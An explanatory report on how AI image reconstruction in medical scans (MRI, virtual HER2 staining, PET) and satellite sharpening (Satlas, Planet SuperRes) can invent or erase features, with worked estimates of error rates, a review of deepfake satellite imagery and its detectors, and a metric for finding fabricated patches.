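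According to the guidance, removing noise can also accentuate known artifacts. Suppose a false band is 4 brightness levels above its surroundings, and noise that typically varies by 10 levels hides it. If the network cuts the noise to 2 levels and leaves the band unchanged, the band becomes visible because it is now twice the noise. A reader comparing the two images would record a new artifact, even though the band was already in the original.

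Some of the 84.8% may be of this kind, and others may be fabricated features in the strict sense. Iagaru and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but it counts artifacts of every sort, so it does not establish that. According to the manufacturer, some artifacts also change position with the acceleration factor. A second scan at a different factor could therefore expose them, because the anatomy would stay in place.

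#### A false cartilage injury

Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, report a case from a hospital in Bern in which the same product appeared to add an injury. Radiologists injected a contrast agent into the painful right hip of a 30-year-old man and scanned the joint under traction, once with a conventional protocol and once with an accelerated one. The conventional images showed an intact joint. In the accelerated images, a layer of cartilage seemed to have come loose, and there was a diffuse defect on the head of the thigh bone. The false damage appeared in at least 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist could not have dismissed it as a glitch in one slice.

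The accelerated scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds, a minute less than the conventional one, but it also had a much finer resolution, with pixels covering less than a quarter of the area. Signal-to-noise ratio usually grows with the volume of tissue behind each pixel and with the square root of the scan time. By that rule, the accelerated data had about 0.23 × 0.82 ≈ 0.19 of the conventional ratio before the network processed them, if other settings made no difference. The network therefore had to compensate for much more noise than the one-third cut in scan time suggests.

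Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional image as the truth. This is reasonable but not certain, because a coarser scan can miss fine damage and they report no surgical inspection of the joint. The case comes from a real patient and a commercial product, so it is closer to everyday practice than the fastMRI entries. They describe no harm to the patient and note that cartilage defects are not life-threatening. A second, conventional scan exposed the error, but hospitals buy acceleration to avoid that second scan.

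### Studies that found no loss

Other comparisons are more favourable to accelerated MRI. The largest is a prospective study of suspected stroke by Altmann and colleagues in *Radiology*. The trade outlet AuntMinnie reports that 211 people took part and that doctors confirmed a stroke in 79. The accelerated and conventional scans were interchangeable on most quality measures, and readers rated the accelerated images higher for overall quality and diagnostic confidence. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning MRI Have an Impact in Suspected Stroke Cases?* reports that acceleration cut imaging time by more than 75%, or over 11 minutes. Faster scans matter in a stroke because brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment.

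This is good evidence for using these scans in suspected stroke. Higher diagnostic confidence is harder to interpret, because it helps a patient only if accuracy also improves, and a convincing false lesion would raise a reader's confidence too.

*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* retrospectively tested Deep Resolve in 26 patients who had both conventional and accelerated scans at one centre in autumn 2023. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences without knowing which scans were accelerated, and found that the accelerated scans maintained image quality. But they did not assess diagnostic accuracy. Only 28 of the pairs showed the brain, and only five were FLAIR sequences, the type in which the false temporal-lobe signals appeared.

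Chance cannot explain the difference between this study's result and the 84.8% that Hakim and colleagues reported. If new artifacts occur in most sequences, readers who look for them should find some even in a study of 26 patients. The two groups probably measured different things, since a five-point quality grade reflects a small artifact only if it is bad enough to lower the grade. Their scan settings and software versions may also have differed.

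*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), another retrospective study, did examine lesions. Three readers reviewed scans of 47 consecutive patients, reconstructed with and without super-resolution, and detected metastases better with it. This is useful, since a metastasis can be only a few millimetres across and would be easy for a network to erase. But deep learning produced both sets of images, so the study shows that one network served the readers better than another and leaves open how either compares with a conventional scan.

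#### How rare an error these studies could detect

Small studies can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If a study of n patients finds no case of an error, the highest true rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this to the sizes of several studies, under the generous assumption that every patient was checked for fabricated lesions and none were found.

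| Patients examined | Highest plausible rate after no errors |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 132 | 2.2% |

The 132 are the stroke study participants without a confirmed stroke, so any apparent stroke lesion in their images would have been suspect. A product that gave one patient in 100 a false lesion could easily pass all of these tests.

Healthy volunteers can reveal fabricated lesions, because nearly anything that looks like disease in their scans is false, but testing whether the network removes real lesions requires patients with known disease. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans*, Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues (2025) tested another product, DeepFoqus-Accelerate, on both groups. They scanned 18 healthy volunteers and added public fastMRI scans with a range of diseases, at up to fourfold acceleration.

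Differences in acceleration factor probably explain part of the disagreement in this literature. Muckley and colleagues found the fourfold images mostly good and the eightfold ones doubtful. In the 2019 challenge, which used knee scans, every eightfold entry had begun to miss disease. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, likewise associate the risk of invented or disappearing lesions with very high acceleration, and urge hospitals to evaluate the tools for themselves. The hip case fits this pattern less well because its nominal factor was only three, up from two in the conventional scan, though the finer resolution made the task harder than the factor alone suggests.

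### How virtual staining could give a false HER2 result

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make their structure visible. Some stains also mark specific proteins. In a HER2 test, an antibody attaches to HER2, a protein that certain breast cancers carry in large amounts on the surface of their cells, and a dye makes the antibody visible as a brown outline. The result helps doctors decide whether to give a patient drugs that target HER2.

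Virtual staining replaces chemical staining with image translation. A network takes an image of tissue that is unstained or has an ordinary stain, and generates the image that the special stain would have produced. This saves time and tissue. But no antibody is applied, so the network has to infer the amount of protein from features that tend to accompany it, such as cell shape. If two tumours look the same in the input but differ in HER2, the network will get at least one of them wrong.

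Small errors matter because the score depends on a cutoff. Under the usual rules, a tumour is positive (3+) if more than 10% of its cells have a strong and complete outline. A smaller share makes the result equivocal (2+), and the laboratory then runs a genetic test to settle it. Suppose a pathologist examines 1,000 tumour cells, and a real stain would strongly outline 80 of them, or 8%. The laboratory would then run the genetic test. If the network darkens the outlines of another 30 cells, the share becomes 11% and the tumour counts as positive. The two images would look nearly the same, but the patient could start a drug that doesn't suit the tumour, without the genetic test that might have prevented this.

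Extra cells can shift the score too. If 120 of 1,000 cells have strong outlines, the share is 12%. Adding 440 false cells without outlines lowers it to 8.3%. CycleGAN added nuclei at that rate to the frozen tissue sections, although that task did not involve HER2. This error would be less dangerous than leaving out the brown outlines altogether, because an equivocal score leads to the genetic test. Without the outlines, the tumour would score 0, no further test would follow, and the patient might miss an effective treatment.

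These examples are inferred from the scoring rules, not drawn from real patients, but specialists take the general risk seriously. In a paper on virtual staining quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, Huang and colleagues describe errors by generative models that range from slight inconsistencies of colour or structure to entirely fabricated content. A pathologist's opinion that a virtual slide looks genuine is weak evidence against such errors. A better test is to compare the HER2 scores that pathologists give to virtual and chemical slides of the same tumour, especially for tumours near the 10% line, because agreement on a large set of clear-cut tumours could hide frequent mistakes near that line.

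### Synthetic PET and attenuation correction

In nuclear medicine, AI can fabricate a feature in the image the doctor reads, or introduce an error into a hidden map used to calculate that image. PET is the main example. The scanner detects pairs of photons that arise from the tracer and leave the body in opposite directions. A bright spot where tracer has collected in the wrong place may mean a cancer has spread.

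In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) review the taxonomy in DREAM, the position statement from nuclear-medicine researchers. The error types they list include fabricated patterns of uptake, tracer activity in the wrong anatomical location, and wrong standardised uptake values (SUVs). An SUV is the tracer concentration at a point divided by the concentration that would result if the tracer spread evenly through the body. Alshahrani and Behzad warn that doctors could mistake fabricated uptake for a metastasis.

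Synthetic PET, in which a network produces a PET image from a CT or MRI scan, carries this risk most directly. CT records how dense a tissue is, while a common PET tracer shows how much sugar it consumes. A lymph node of normal size can contain cancer, and an enlarged one may only be inflamed. The network can learn which appearances usually go with high sugar uptake, but the CT may not contain enough information to predict uptake in these nodes.

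A network can also reduce the noise in a real PET scan taken with less tracer. Suppose a small area of ordinary tissue yields 100 photon counts at full dose, and a small tumour of the same size yields 150. Random variation is about the square root of the count, or 10, so the difference of 50 is five times the typical variation. At a tenth of the dose, the averages are 10 and 15, and about 8% of ordinary areas will reach 15 or more by chance. A real tumour and a chance cluster then look the same in the data at that spot, so the network will fabricate tumours if it sharpens such clusters and remove real ones if it smooths them away.

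#### Errors in a map that nobody reads

Attenuation correction is a more forgiving use. The body absorbs many of the photons before they reach the detectors, and the software has to make up for the loss. For a pair of photons that crosses L centimetres of soft tissue in total, it multiplies the count by about

e^(0.096 × L)

For 20 centimetres of tissue, the attenuation correction factor is 6.8. The software needs a map of the tissue to calculate this factor. A combined PET and CT scanner takes the map from the CT. A combined PET and MRI scanner has no CT, but a synthetic CT can provide the map.

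As in radiotherapy, a small error does little damage here. Removing a lesion 1 centimetre across that is 5% denser than its surroundings changes the correction factor by about 0.5%. Large errors in air or bone matter more. If the network fills a 2-centimetre air cavity with soft tissue, the software uses 20 centimetres of tissue where it should use 18, and the corrected count along that line comes out 21% too high. The same mistake affects a radiotherapy beam less, because PET photons have less energy and tissue stops more of them.

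Not every line through a lesion crosses the cavity. If a third of them do, simple averaging gives an error of about 7%, which would turn an SUV of 4.0 into 4.3. That could distort a comparison between scans before and after treatment, though it would seldom make a tumour appear where none exists. The error is hard to trace because the affected area looks only slightly brighter on the PET image, and the doctor reading that image may never open the map that caused the error.

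These calculations show how errors could arise in nuclear medicine and how large they might be for a given mistake, but neither the calculations nor a taxonomy can show how often errors occur. Alshahrani and Behzad note that researchers have tested remedies for hallucination mostly on benchmarks, with limited evidence from clinical work.

### Why harm would be hard to document

None of these medical cases includes a documented injury to a patient. This is partly reassuring, because radiologists rarely rely on a single sequence, and the temporal-lobe artifacts show how the rest of an examination can expose a false lesion. But these cases came to light because a trusted image was available for comparison, and doctors are least likely to act on an error when they have such an image.

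Without the conventional scan, the man with the painful hip might have had an operation. A surgeon who found healthy cartilage would probably have assumed the scan was an ordinary false positive, since MRI was never perfect. A removed feature is even harder to trace. If a network erases a small tumour and a scan a year later shows a larger one, doctors would naturally conclude that the tumour is new or grew quickly. Neither patient would be counted as harmed by AI reconstruction.

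Review by a radiologist protects less against fabricated features than against errors from other kinds of AI. Alshahrani and Behzad cite studies of software that marks possible nodules on chest X-rays. Its false-positive rates fell from between 5.8% and 27.6% before review to between 2.4% and 12.6% with radiologists' oversight. Those radiologists could check each mark against the real X-ray, but when a network has produced the image itself, the image they would check against already contains the false nodule.

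A hospital could measure the problem by taking both scans for a random sample of its patients and having radiologists report on each scan separately. If the network creates or removes an important finding in one patient in 1,000, the hospital would need to scan about 3,000 people both ways to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

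## Fabricated and removed features in satellite images and maps

Checking a sharpened image against a trusted one is easier in mapping than in medicine, because a second photograph doesn't require a patient's time and some governments publish detailed aerial photographs that anyone can use for comparison. But those photographs cover only a small part of the world, and people most want sharpened images of the places they don't cover. The best-documented errors come from a free global layer and from Planet's commercial product.

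### Satlas, a sharpened layer for the whole world

In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, launched Satlas, a website of maps that neural networks derive from satellite images. According to the institute's *Satlas Explorer*, one layer consists of Sentinel-2 images sharpened from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5, so each original pixel becomes 16. The institute adapted ESRGAN, the design that Planet also uses, to take between 6 and 18 Sentinel-2 images of each place. It trained the network on sets of these images, each paired with an aerial photograph from NAIP, a US government programme.

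*Satlas Super Resolution*, the notes the Allen Institute for AI published with its code, lists two kinds of error in the network's output. The network sometimes draws vessels on water or cars on a highway. The input images can span a few months, and a ship is unlikely to have stayed in one place for that long, so a ship in the output may not match the scene at any one moment. The network also sometimes draws trees or bushes in place of a building, or a building in place of trees. This happens more often in places that look very different from the United States, and the notes show an example from Kota, India. In an article carried by The Verge Today, Ani Kembhavi, the institute's senior director of computer vision, described a milder error in which the network might draw a rectangular building as a trapezium.

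The Kota error is to be expected with out-of-distribution data, since every training pair came from the United States. It was also hard to measure because NAIP does not photograph India, so the developers had no matching high-resolution images. Their test images included places in Bolivia, France, South Africa and Japan, where they could only judge the output by eye or find another reference. When the institute launched the site, it said in *Satlas* that it would keep exploring ways to quantify accuracy.

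#### Counting false buildings

In *Zooming Out on Zooming In*, the Satlas developers counted errors in generated images of the United States. An expert counted the buildings in 256 aerial photographs that the developers had kept out of training, then in the versions that two networks generated from Sentinel-2 images of the same places. The networks were an ESRGAN and an early diffusion model, SR3.

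| Network | Real buildings reproduced | False buildings per image |
|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 94.7% | 0.41 |
| SR3 | 81.8% | 0.43 |

The developers concluded that diffusion models produce realistic but inaccurate images. But the two networks fabricated buildings at almost the same rate and differed mainly in how many real ones they removed. If a typical image contained 20 buildings, ESRGAN would remove about one and SR3 between three and four, and both would remove more buildings than they fabricated. SR3 also made errors that a building count doesn't include, such as adding roads that did not exist and replacing a river with a grassy field.

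The full dataset has about 1.2 million image pairs covering 113,000 square kilometres, or roughly 0.094 square kilometres per pair. At 0.41 invented buildings per image, ESRGAN added about four per square kilometre. At that rate, a town of 100 square kilometres would have more than 400. This is a rough figure for American places within 20 kilometres of a city. It is based on one person's count and a network trained for the study, not the final Satlas layer, which may be better in the United States and worse in Kota.

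*InfScene-SR* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a diffusion method that sharpens very large scenes, and it checks for invented structure. An inserted or deleted object should appear in an error map as a compact bright spot, and the paper's example had none. A network that labels each pixel scored 0.758 on the real fine images and 0.755 on the sharpened ones, measured by the overlap between predicted and correct areas. But it also scored 0.725 on images enlarged by simple interpolation, so the task needed little fine detail, and the test could easily have missed a few false objects. An error map can also miss an object if its brightness is close to that of the real ground.

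The Satlas developers found that their sharpened images were useful mainly for people to look at. A network that detected wind turbines scored 0.888 on the original Sentinel-2 images and 0.706 on the images sharpened by ESRGAN. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the sharpened layer as evidence, because the people who benefit from its clearer appearance must also tell real buildings from invented ones by eye.

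#### Should volunteers trace from it?

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers draw, partly by tracing roads and buildings from aerial and satellite images. After Satlas appeared, contributors discussed whether to use its sharpened layer. One thought it too poor for tracing small buildings but good enough to check for new streets or large construction. Another objected that if the original images could not show a new street, invented images could not either.

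The objection is correct that a network cannot recover what none of its inputs recorded. But Satlas combines up to 18 images, which a volunteer would struggle to do by eye, so a street that is faint in each image may be clear in the combined one. However, a volunteer looking at the sharpened layer cannot tell such a street from one that the network added only because streets usually run between houses.

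Contributors who checked places they knew reached different conclusions. One found no invented features and thought the layer was good enough to map from until new aerial photographs were available. Another saw railway yards in Mexico that looked like concrete, with ridges that did not follow the real tracks. A third found patterns like buildings on two islands in a recently flooded reservoir in Quebec, and more false detail in the water around them. These are individual reports, but they match the developers' list of errors, and the failures occurred in kinds of places that training images from near American cities would seldom include.

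Nobody in the discussion reported a false street or building that had entered OpenStreetMap from Satlas. However, one contributor described deleting non-existent buildings that other volunteers had added from outlines detected by Microsoft's software. Volunteers were supposed to check those outlines before accepting them, but the contributor said many did not. A false building in Satlas could reach the map in the same way, and it would then look like any other building that someone had traced.

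### Planet SuperRes

Planet's SuperRes sharpens images from 3 metres per pixel to 2, so each original pixel becomes 2.25 new ones, compared with 16 for the Allen Institute's network. Planet's *SuperRes Overview* reports a dataset of 120,476 image pairs: 100,476 for training, 10,000 for checking progress during training and 10,000 for the final test. The reference image in each pair came from Planet's SkySat satellites, which record half-metre pixels. Davis and colleagues used only SkySat images taken within 4 degrees of straight overhead, because a slanted view shifts tall buildings and shows their sides.

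On the 10,000 test images, SuperRes had a structural similarity of 0.876 and a PSNR of 33.53 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.1% of the maximum pixel value. Planet's main measure was LPIPS, which compares the features that a pre-trained network extracts from two images. Planet reports it as 1 − LPIPS, so higher is better, and SuperRes scored 0.961. The developers prefer this measure because it agrees better with human judgements of similarity. It is also close to the perceptual loss they used in training, so a high score partly shows that training succeeded. None of these measures counts false or missing objects, whereas OpenSR-test tries to.

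The same network succeeded in some published examples and failed in others. Lettering on the roof of the Chase Center, an arena in San Francisco, was indistinct in the 3-metre image but legible in the sharpened one. At a shipping port, the network sharpened the edges of ships and container stacks but could distort finer structures such as cranes. It failed most clearly on the crowded car park, where it produced misshapen cars.

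The cars were so difficult because they are small relative to the pixels. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 square metres, or two pixels of the sharpened image. To show which way it is parked, the network has to place those two pixels side by side in the right direction, using an input in which a single pixel covers slightly more ground than the whole car. The sharpened image probably still shows that the car park is busy, so an analyst could use it to estimate how full the car park is, but should not use it to count the cars or look for a particular one.

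#### How the network predicts its own error

To produce the confidence map, which Planet calls the Confidence Layer, Davis and colleagues added a second output, or head, to the generator. The first head produces the sharpened image. The second predicts how far each of its pixels will be from the true image, measured as mean absolute error (MAE). During training, the program compares the sharpened image with the SkySat reference, calculates the actual error and adjusts the second head to bring its prediction closer. A customer has no SkySat reference, so in use the head predicts the error from the 3-metre image alone. Planet then converts the prediction to a score from 0 to 100:

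confidence = 100 × (1 − min(MAE / 2500, 1))

A predicted error of zero scores 100, an error of 1,250 scores 50, and any error of 2,500 or more scores 0.

If the network invents a shed whose brightness differs from the true ground's by 250 units, and the second head predicts this error perfectly, the score is 100 × (1 − 250/2500) = 90. A customer would probably take 90 to mean that the shed is almost certainly there, although it does not exist and the layer has worked as designed. The units are probably Planet's usual units for surface reflectance, in which 10,000 means that the ground reflects all the light reaching it. On that scale, 250 units is 2.5% of full reflectance, which could easily be the difference between a dull roof and the soil around it. It is also close to the network's typical error of 2.1%, if Planet calculated PSNR on the same scale.

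The score therefore measures expected brightness error, while someone using the image as evidence wants to know whether an object is there. A false object that contrasts strongly with the ground causes a large brightness error, but one that blends in causes only a small error. This makes the score less useful for judging whether low-contrast objects, including camouflaged ones, are really there, which matters because Planet lists defence and intelligence among the product's uses.

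#### Rare errors are harder to flag

The second head also tends to underestimate large but uncommon errors. Planet trains it with L1 loss, and the best prediction under L1 loss is the median of the possible errors, not their average. Suppose that, among places that look the same in the 3-metre image, the sharpened pixel is off by 50 units in 80% of cases and by 1,500 in the other 20%, where the network has drawn an object that is not there. The average error is 340, which would give a confidence of 86. The median error is 50, so a perfectly trained head would give a confidence of 98 in every case, including the 20% where the object is false.

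This may help explain why the layer worked for the car park. Errors are common wherever cars are packed together, so the median error there is high. But if the network usually draws a certain kind of field correctly, the median error for such fields is low, even when one of them contains a false shed. The real head is not perfectly trained and may not behave exactly this way, but the training rule favors this behavior.

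The head is also limited by its input. If two scenes produce the same 3-metre image, they get the same sharpened picture and the same confidence, although the picture can match at most one of them. The head can learn that the network often makes mistakes in car parks, but it cannot determine which cars in a given picture are wrong.

#### Other errors in the same score

A low score does not necessarily mean that a feature is fabricated either. The two kinds of satellite record slightly different brightness for the same ground, and their images never line up perfectly. The second head learns to predict these differences along with the network's mistakes. Davis and colleagues also list variation between sensors, changing conditions in space, and artifacts from resampling the images to 3 metres. A slight misalignment between the two images causes a large error at the edge of a bright object.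 This lowers the scores of small bright targets, so a real white lorry could score lower than an invented grey shed.

Planet gives the layer an accuracy of 0.993, which it describes as a direct comparison between the predicted and actual errors. If the figure is one minus the average difference on a scale from 0 to 1, a layer that was perfect for 99.3% of pixels and completely wrong for the rest would get the same score. A square kilometre contains 250,000 two-metre pixels, and 0.7% of them is 1,750, enough to cover 70 houses of 100 square metres each. The errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

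Even so, the layer is an advantage over Satlas, which gives users no comparable warning for individual pixels. It also needs no extra run of the network, unlike uncertainty maps made by running a diffusion model many times. An analyst can reasonably look for another image when the score is low, but a high score is much weaker evidence that everything in the area is real.

### Deliberate fakes

Satlas and SuperRes are meant to show real places accurately, and they fabricate features by mistake. People also make false satellite images on purpose, and false places appeared on maps long before AI. According to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), mapmakers have added fictional towns to catch anyone who copied their work, and in the 1970s an official Michigan highway map included two invented towns, Beatosu and Goblu, as a joke about college sports.

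Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography*, used CycleGAN to make satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, that looked like other cities. They trained it to translate street maps into satellite images of Seattle or Beijing, then gave it Tacoma's street map. The output roughly kept Tacoma's roads and building positions. The Seattle version had low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version had taller buildings that cast dark shadows. Casual viewers might attribute the odd colours and shadows to poor image quality.

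Zhao and colleagues made these images to develop ways of detecting them, because they could find no accessible examples that anyone else had made with a GAN. Their experiment also helps explain the errors in Satlas. A generator trained on one city uses that city's appearance to fill in whatever the input doesn't specify. Zhao and colleagues deliberately applied their generator to a different city from the one it had learned. The Allen Institute created a milder mismatch when it applied a network trained on images of the United States to Kota. Its network received real images of Kota, which constrained the output much more than a street map would have.

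#### How well detectors work

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses 26 measurements of each image tile, covering spatial patterns, the distribution of colours, and the strength of coarse and fine detail. *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) retested this detector on the same dataset and compared it with the paper's own detector. The dataset has 4,032 real tiles from Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing and an equal number of fakes.

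Chen and colleagues started from the idea that GANs reproduce broad shapes well but make mistakes in fine texture that people rarely notice. Their program cuts each tile into small blocks and separates the blocks into components, from coarse to fine. It finds the components that best distinguish real tiles from fake ones and combines their results into one decision. The table gives the F1 scores of both detectors.

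| Condition of the tiles | Detector by Zhao and colleagues | Geo-DefakeHop |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Shrunk to a quarter of the width | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Strong added noise | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The perfect score applies to one generator and three cities. The training and test tiles came from a random split of the same collection and had been altered in the same way, so the detector was never tested on an unfamiliar city, generator or kind of damage. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger dataset with more cities and several generators.

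If fakes were rare, most of the older detector's alarms would be false. It caught 92% of the fakes but also flagged about 19% of the real tiles. With equal numbers of real and fake tiles, most of the tiles it flagged were fake. If only one tile in 1,000 were fake, however, then in a million tiles it would catch about 920 of the 1,000 fakes and flag about 190,000 real tiles, so only about one flagged tile in 200 would be fake.

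*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) used a much larger collection of 138,064 images, with fakes from two kinds of GAN. A vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image to one another, classified 95.1% of test images correctly, compared with 87.0% for a more conventional network. The conventional network sometimes labelled real deserts, cloudy stretches of ocean and noisy images as fake because they had so little structure. The transformer handled these images better.

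Many forgeries will alter only part of a real image, for example by adding a missile launcher to a base. A detector then has to find the altered area. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) points out that collections of wholly generated images cannot test this, and that many existing datasets lack a mask showing the changed pixels. *GDD* (2026), which introduces another dataset, likewise finds too little data to measure progress reliably. High detection scores are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch small, careful forgeries.

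### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator called Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026), a product manager at Google, invited users to zoom in on a place, press a button and type whatever they wanted to see, such as ancient Pompeii reconstructed for a history class or a new cabin beside a lake. The tool captured the user's current map view and changed it to fit the request (Google, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*).

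Researchers immediately tried less innocent requests. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), Henk van Ess, who investigates events using public sources, said he had asked for scenes including a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, and that the tool refused none of his requests. NPR's reporters made images of a fire on Iran's Kharg Island and a flood around the US Capitol. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons, showed a fake Russian missile silo he had placed beside a real one.

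Google withdrew the feature on 31 July. In a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth and said it had seen them share generated images that appeared to break its rules. It promised stronger safeguards. Google also stressed that other users never saw the generated images in the main view of Google Earth (Axios, *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*). By that account, the public map was not altered, but people could still share screenshots of the generated images elsewhere.

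Every generated image had an invisible watermark, SynthID, which Google said people could check with its Gemini app or Google Lens. Korda reports that researchers quickly disproved this claim. He also objects that viewers have to check images themselves, and that people who see a shocking picture on social media will rarely do so.

### Why these tools do not show whether a sharpened image is faithful

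Fake detectors and watermarks would not help a Satlas or SuperRes customer decide which details to believe. They give information about where an image came from, and a neural network produced every image these services deliver. If Planet added a watermark, both the legible roof in San Francisco and the invented cars would have it, and a perfect detector of AI-generated images would flag both.

Tools that locate altered areas have the same problem. They look for a boundary between camera-recorded and network-generated pixels. In a sharpened image, the network generated all the pixels, so a false building has no such boundary around it and has the same fine texture as the real buildings next to it. A detector that looks for traces of GANs might flag an accurate SuperRes image as fake, since ESRGAN is a GAN. Chen and colleagues and Yerzhanuly tested detectors on real and wholly generated images,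 so their studies provide no evidence about sharpened real images.

A genuine image with no watermark or trace of AI can still mislead if it is old or has the wrong caption. Proof of origin is useful against forgers, whose claims depend on people believing that a camera took the picture. But checking whether a sharpened image is faithful requires comparing it with the place itself or with other measurements of it.

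### Evidence of harm

None of the errors in Satlas or SuperRes described here is known to have caused a wrong decision. People who knew the places recognised the errors involving the Mexican railway yards and the Quebec islands before using the images. It is not clear whether errors in places that nobody checked have affected decisions.

Early in the war between Iran and the US and Israel, months before Google launched its tool, Iranian media carried deliberately faked images of damage to a US base in Bahrain. The forger appeared to have used Google Earth pictures and Google's AI. NPR reports that real satellite images later showed damage to the base, but not the damage shown in the fakes. NPR does not describe any military or political decision that relied on them.

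Most of the scenes reported from Google Earth's generator were demonstrations by journalists and researchers, though Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026) describes some users' images as intended for disinformation. A widely followed account on X called the damage to the credibility of satellite imagery catastrophic, but nobody has measured such an effect. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat fears that governments will find it easier to dismiss real satellite images as fake. This is still a prediction, but a plausible one, and such dismissals would do harm even if no forgery fooled anyone.

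Harm from unintended errors would be less obvious. The Allen Institute for AI lists estimating building damage after disasters as one use for high-resolution images. If a relief agency compared a sharpened image from before an earthquake with a real aerial photograph from after it, over an area of 25 square kilometres, the sharpened image would show about 110 buildings that never existed, at the rate found in the American building count. All of them would seem to have been destroyed. If the area had 20,000 buildings, this would add only about half a percentage point to the estimated damage. But rescue teams sent to every missing building would make about 110 unnecessary trips while people elsewhere waited for help.

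## Finding fabricated features by comparison with a reference image

A developer who has a trusted reference image can subtract it from the network's output and inspect the difference. But noise and slight blur leave some difference at almost every pixel, and nobody can inspect thousands of difference images by eye. Developers therefore usually reduce the comparison to one score for the whole image, such as PSNR or SSIM, which a small false structure barely affects.

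### Why whole-image scores miss small structures

PSNR averages error over the whole image, so a small fabricated feature barely changes it. Suppose every pixel of a 512 × 512 CT image is off by 2% of the maximum brightness, which gives a PSNR of 34.0 decibels. If the network also draws a false plaque of 100 pixels, each off by 20%, the PSNR falls to 33.8. Reducing the error elsewhere from 2% to 1.96% would cancel that drop. Similar averaging helps explain why images with false vessels had high SSIM in the fastMRI challenge.

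Kim and colleagues tested several scores on images in which they had placed errors. They simulated low-quality versions of 1,450 brain MRI slices and restored each one three times with a diffusion model. One restoration was normal, one had false patches that contradicted the measurements (intrinsic), and one had false patches that agreed with them (extrinsic). Each altered image had one to three false patches, 16 to 24 pixels wide.

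The table shows how often each score ranks a randomly chosen normal image above a randomly chosen altered one, where 0.50 is chance. The last column covers 300 outputs from ordinary restoration networks, in which people had marked the hallucinations.

| Score | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
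| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE (DINOv3 version) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Even at its best threshold, SSIM missed 99% of the altered images. MS-SSIM did well on errors that contradicted the measurements, but usually gave the altered image the better score when the errors agreed with them. SHAFE, Kim and colleagues' own score, compares the two images patch by patch and gives the worst patches most of the weight. Its result on real outputs is less certain than the other results in its row, because specialists often disagree about which patches are false.

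Scanner makers also test image quality on phantoms, which are objects of known shape, such as a uniform cylinder with discs, wires or bars inside. This works for a linear method, one whose output for two objects together is the sum of its outputs for each alone, because its response to a thin wire predicts how much it will blur anything else. A neural network isn't linear, so it could reproduce every bar in a phantom and still show one loop of bowel as two in a patient's scan. Kc and colleagues point out that tests where readers look for a particular lesion can also miss hallucinations, because hallucinations are hard to predict.

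Whole-image scores follow quality when the method is linear. When Kc and colleagues reconstructed a CT image from more and more viewing angles, dark lesions became easier to see, and PSNR and SSIM rose. Both scores also rose when a network sharpened a coarse CT image, even though the sharpened image contained the double bowel loop and the false plaque.

### How scanning Fourier ring correlation works

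Kc and colleagues therefore compare small patches. Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), adapts a technique that microscopists use to measure resolution. The FDA has listed sFRC in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* since September 2025, for developers of CT and MRI products.

The program first cuts the output and the reference into patches at the same positions. For CT, Kc and colleagues settled on patches of 64 × 64 pixels. With patches 96 pixels wide or more, the accurate area around small errors hid them, and with patches 32 pixels wide or less, the program flagged too many accurate areas.

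Next, a Fourier transform breaks each patch into wave patterns, from broad to fine. Patterns of the same fineness form a ring in the transform. For each ring, the program calculates

FRC = sum of (A × B*) / √(sum of |A|² × sum of |B|²)

where A and B are the strengths of each pattern in the output and the reference. The star marks the complex conjugate, which takes the position of each wave into account. Suppose a ring has just two patterns, with strengths 3 and 4 in the reference. If the output also has 3 and 4, the correlation is 25/25 = 1. If it has 4 and −3, the correlation is (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

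The broadest patterns nearly always match, even in a patch with a false structure, while noise dominates the finest patterns so that they rarely match even in a faithful patch. The patterns between these extremes are the useful ones, so the program finds the crossing point, which is the fineness at which the correlation falls to 0.5. A crossing at low fineness means that the two patches differ even in fairly coarse structure.

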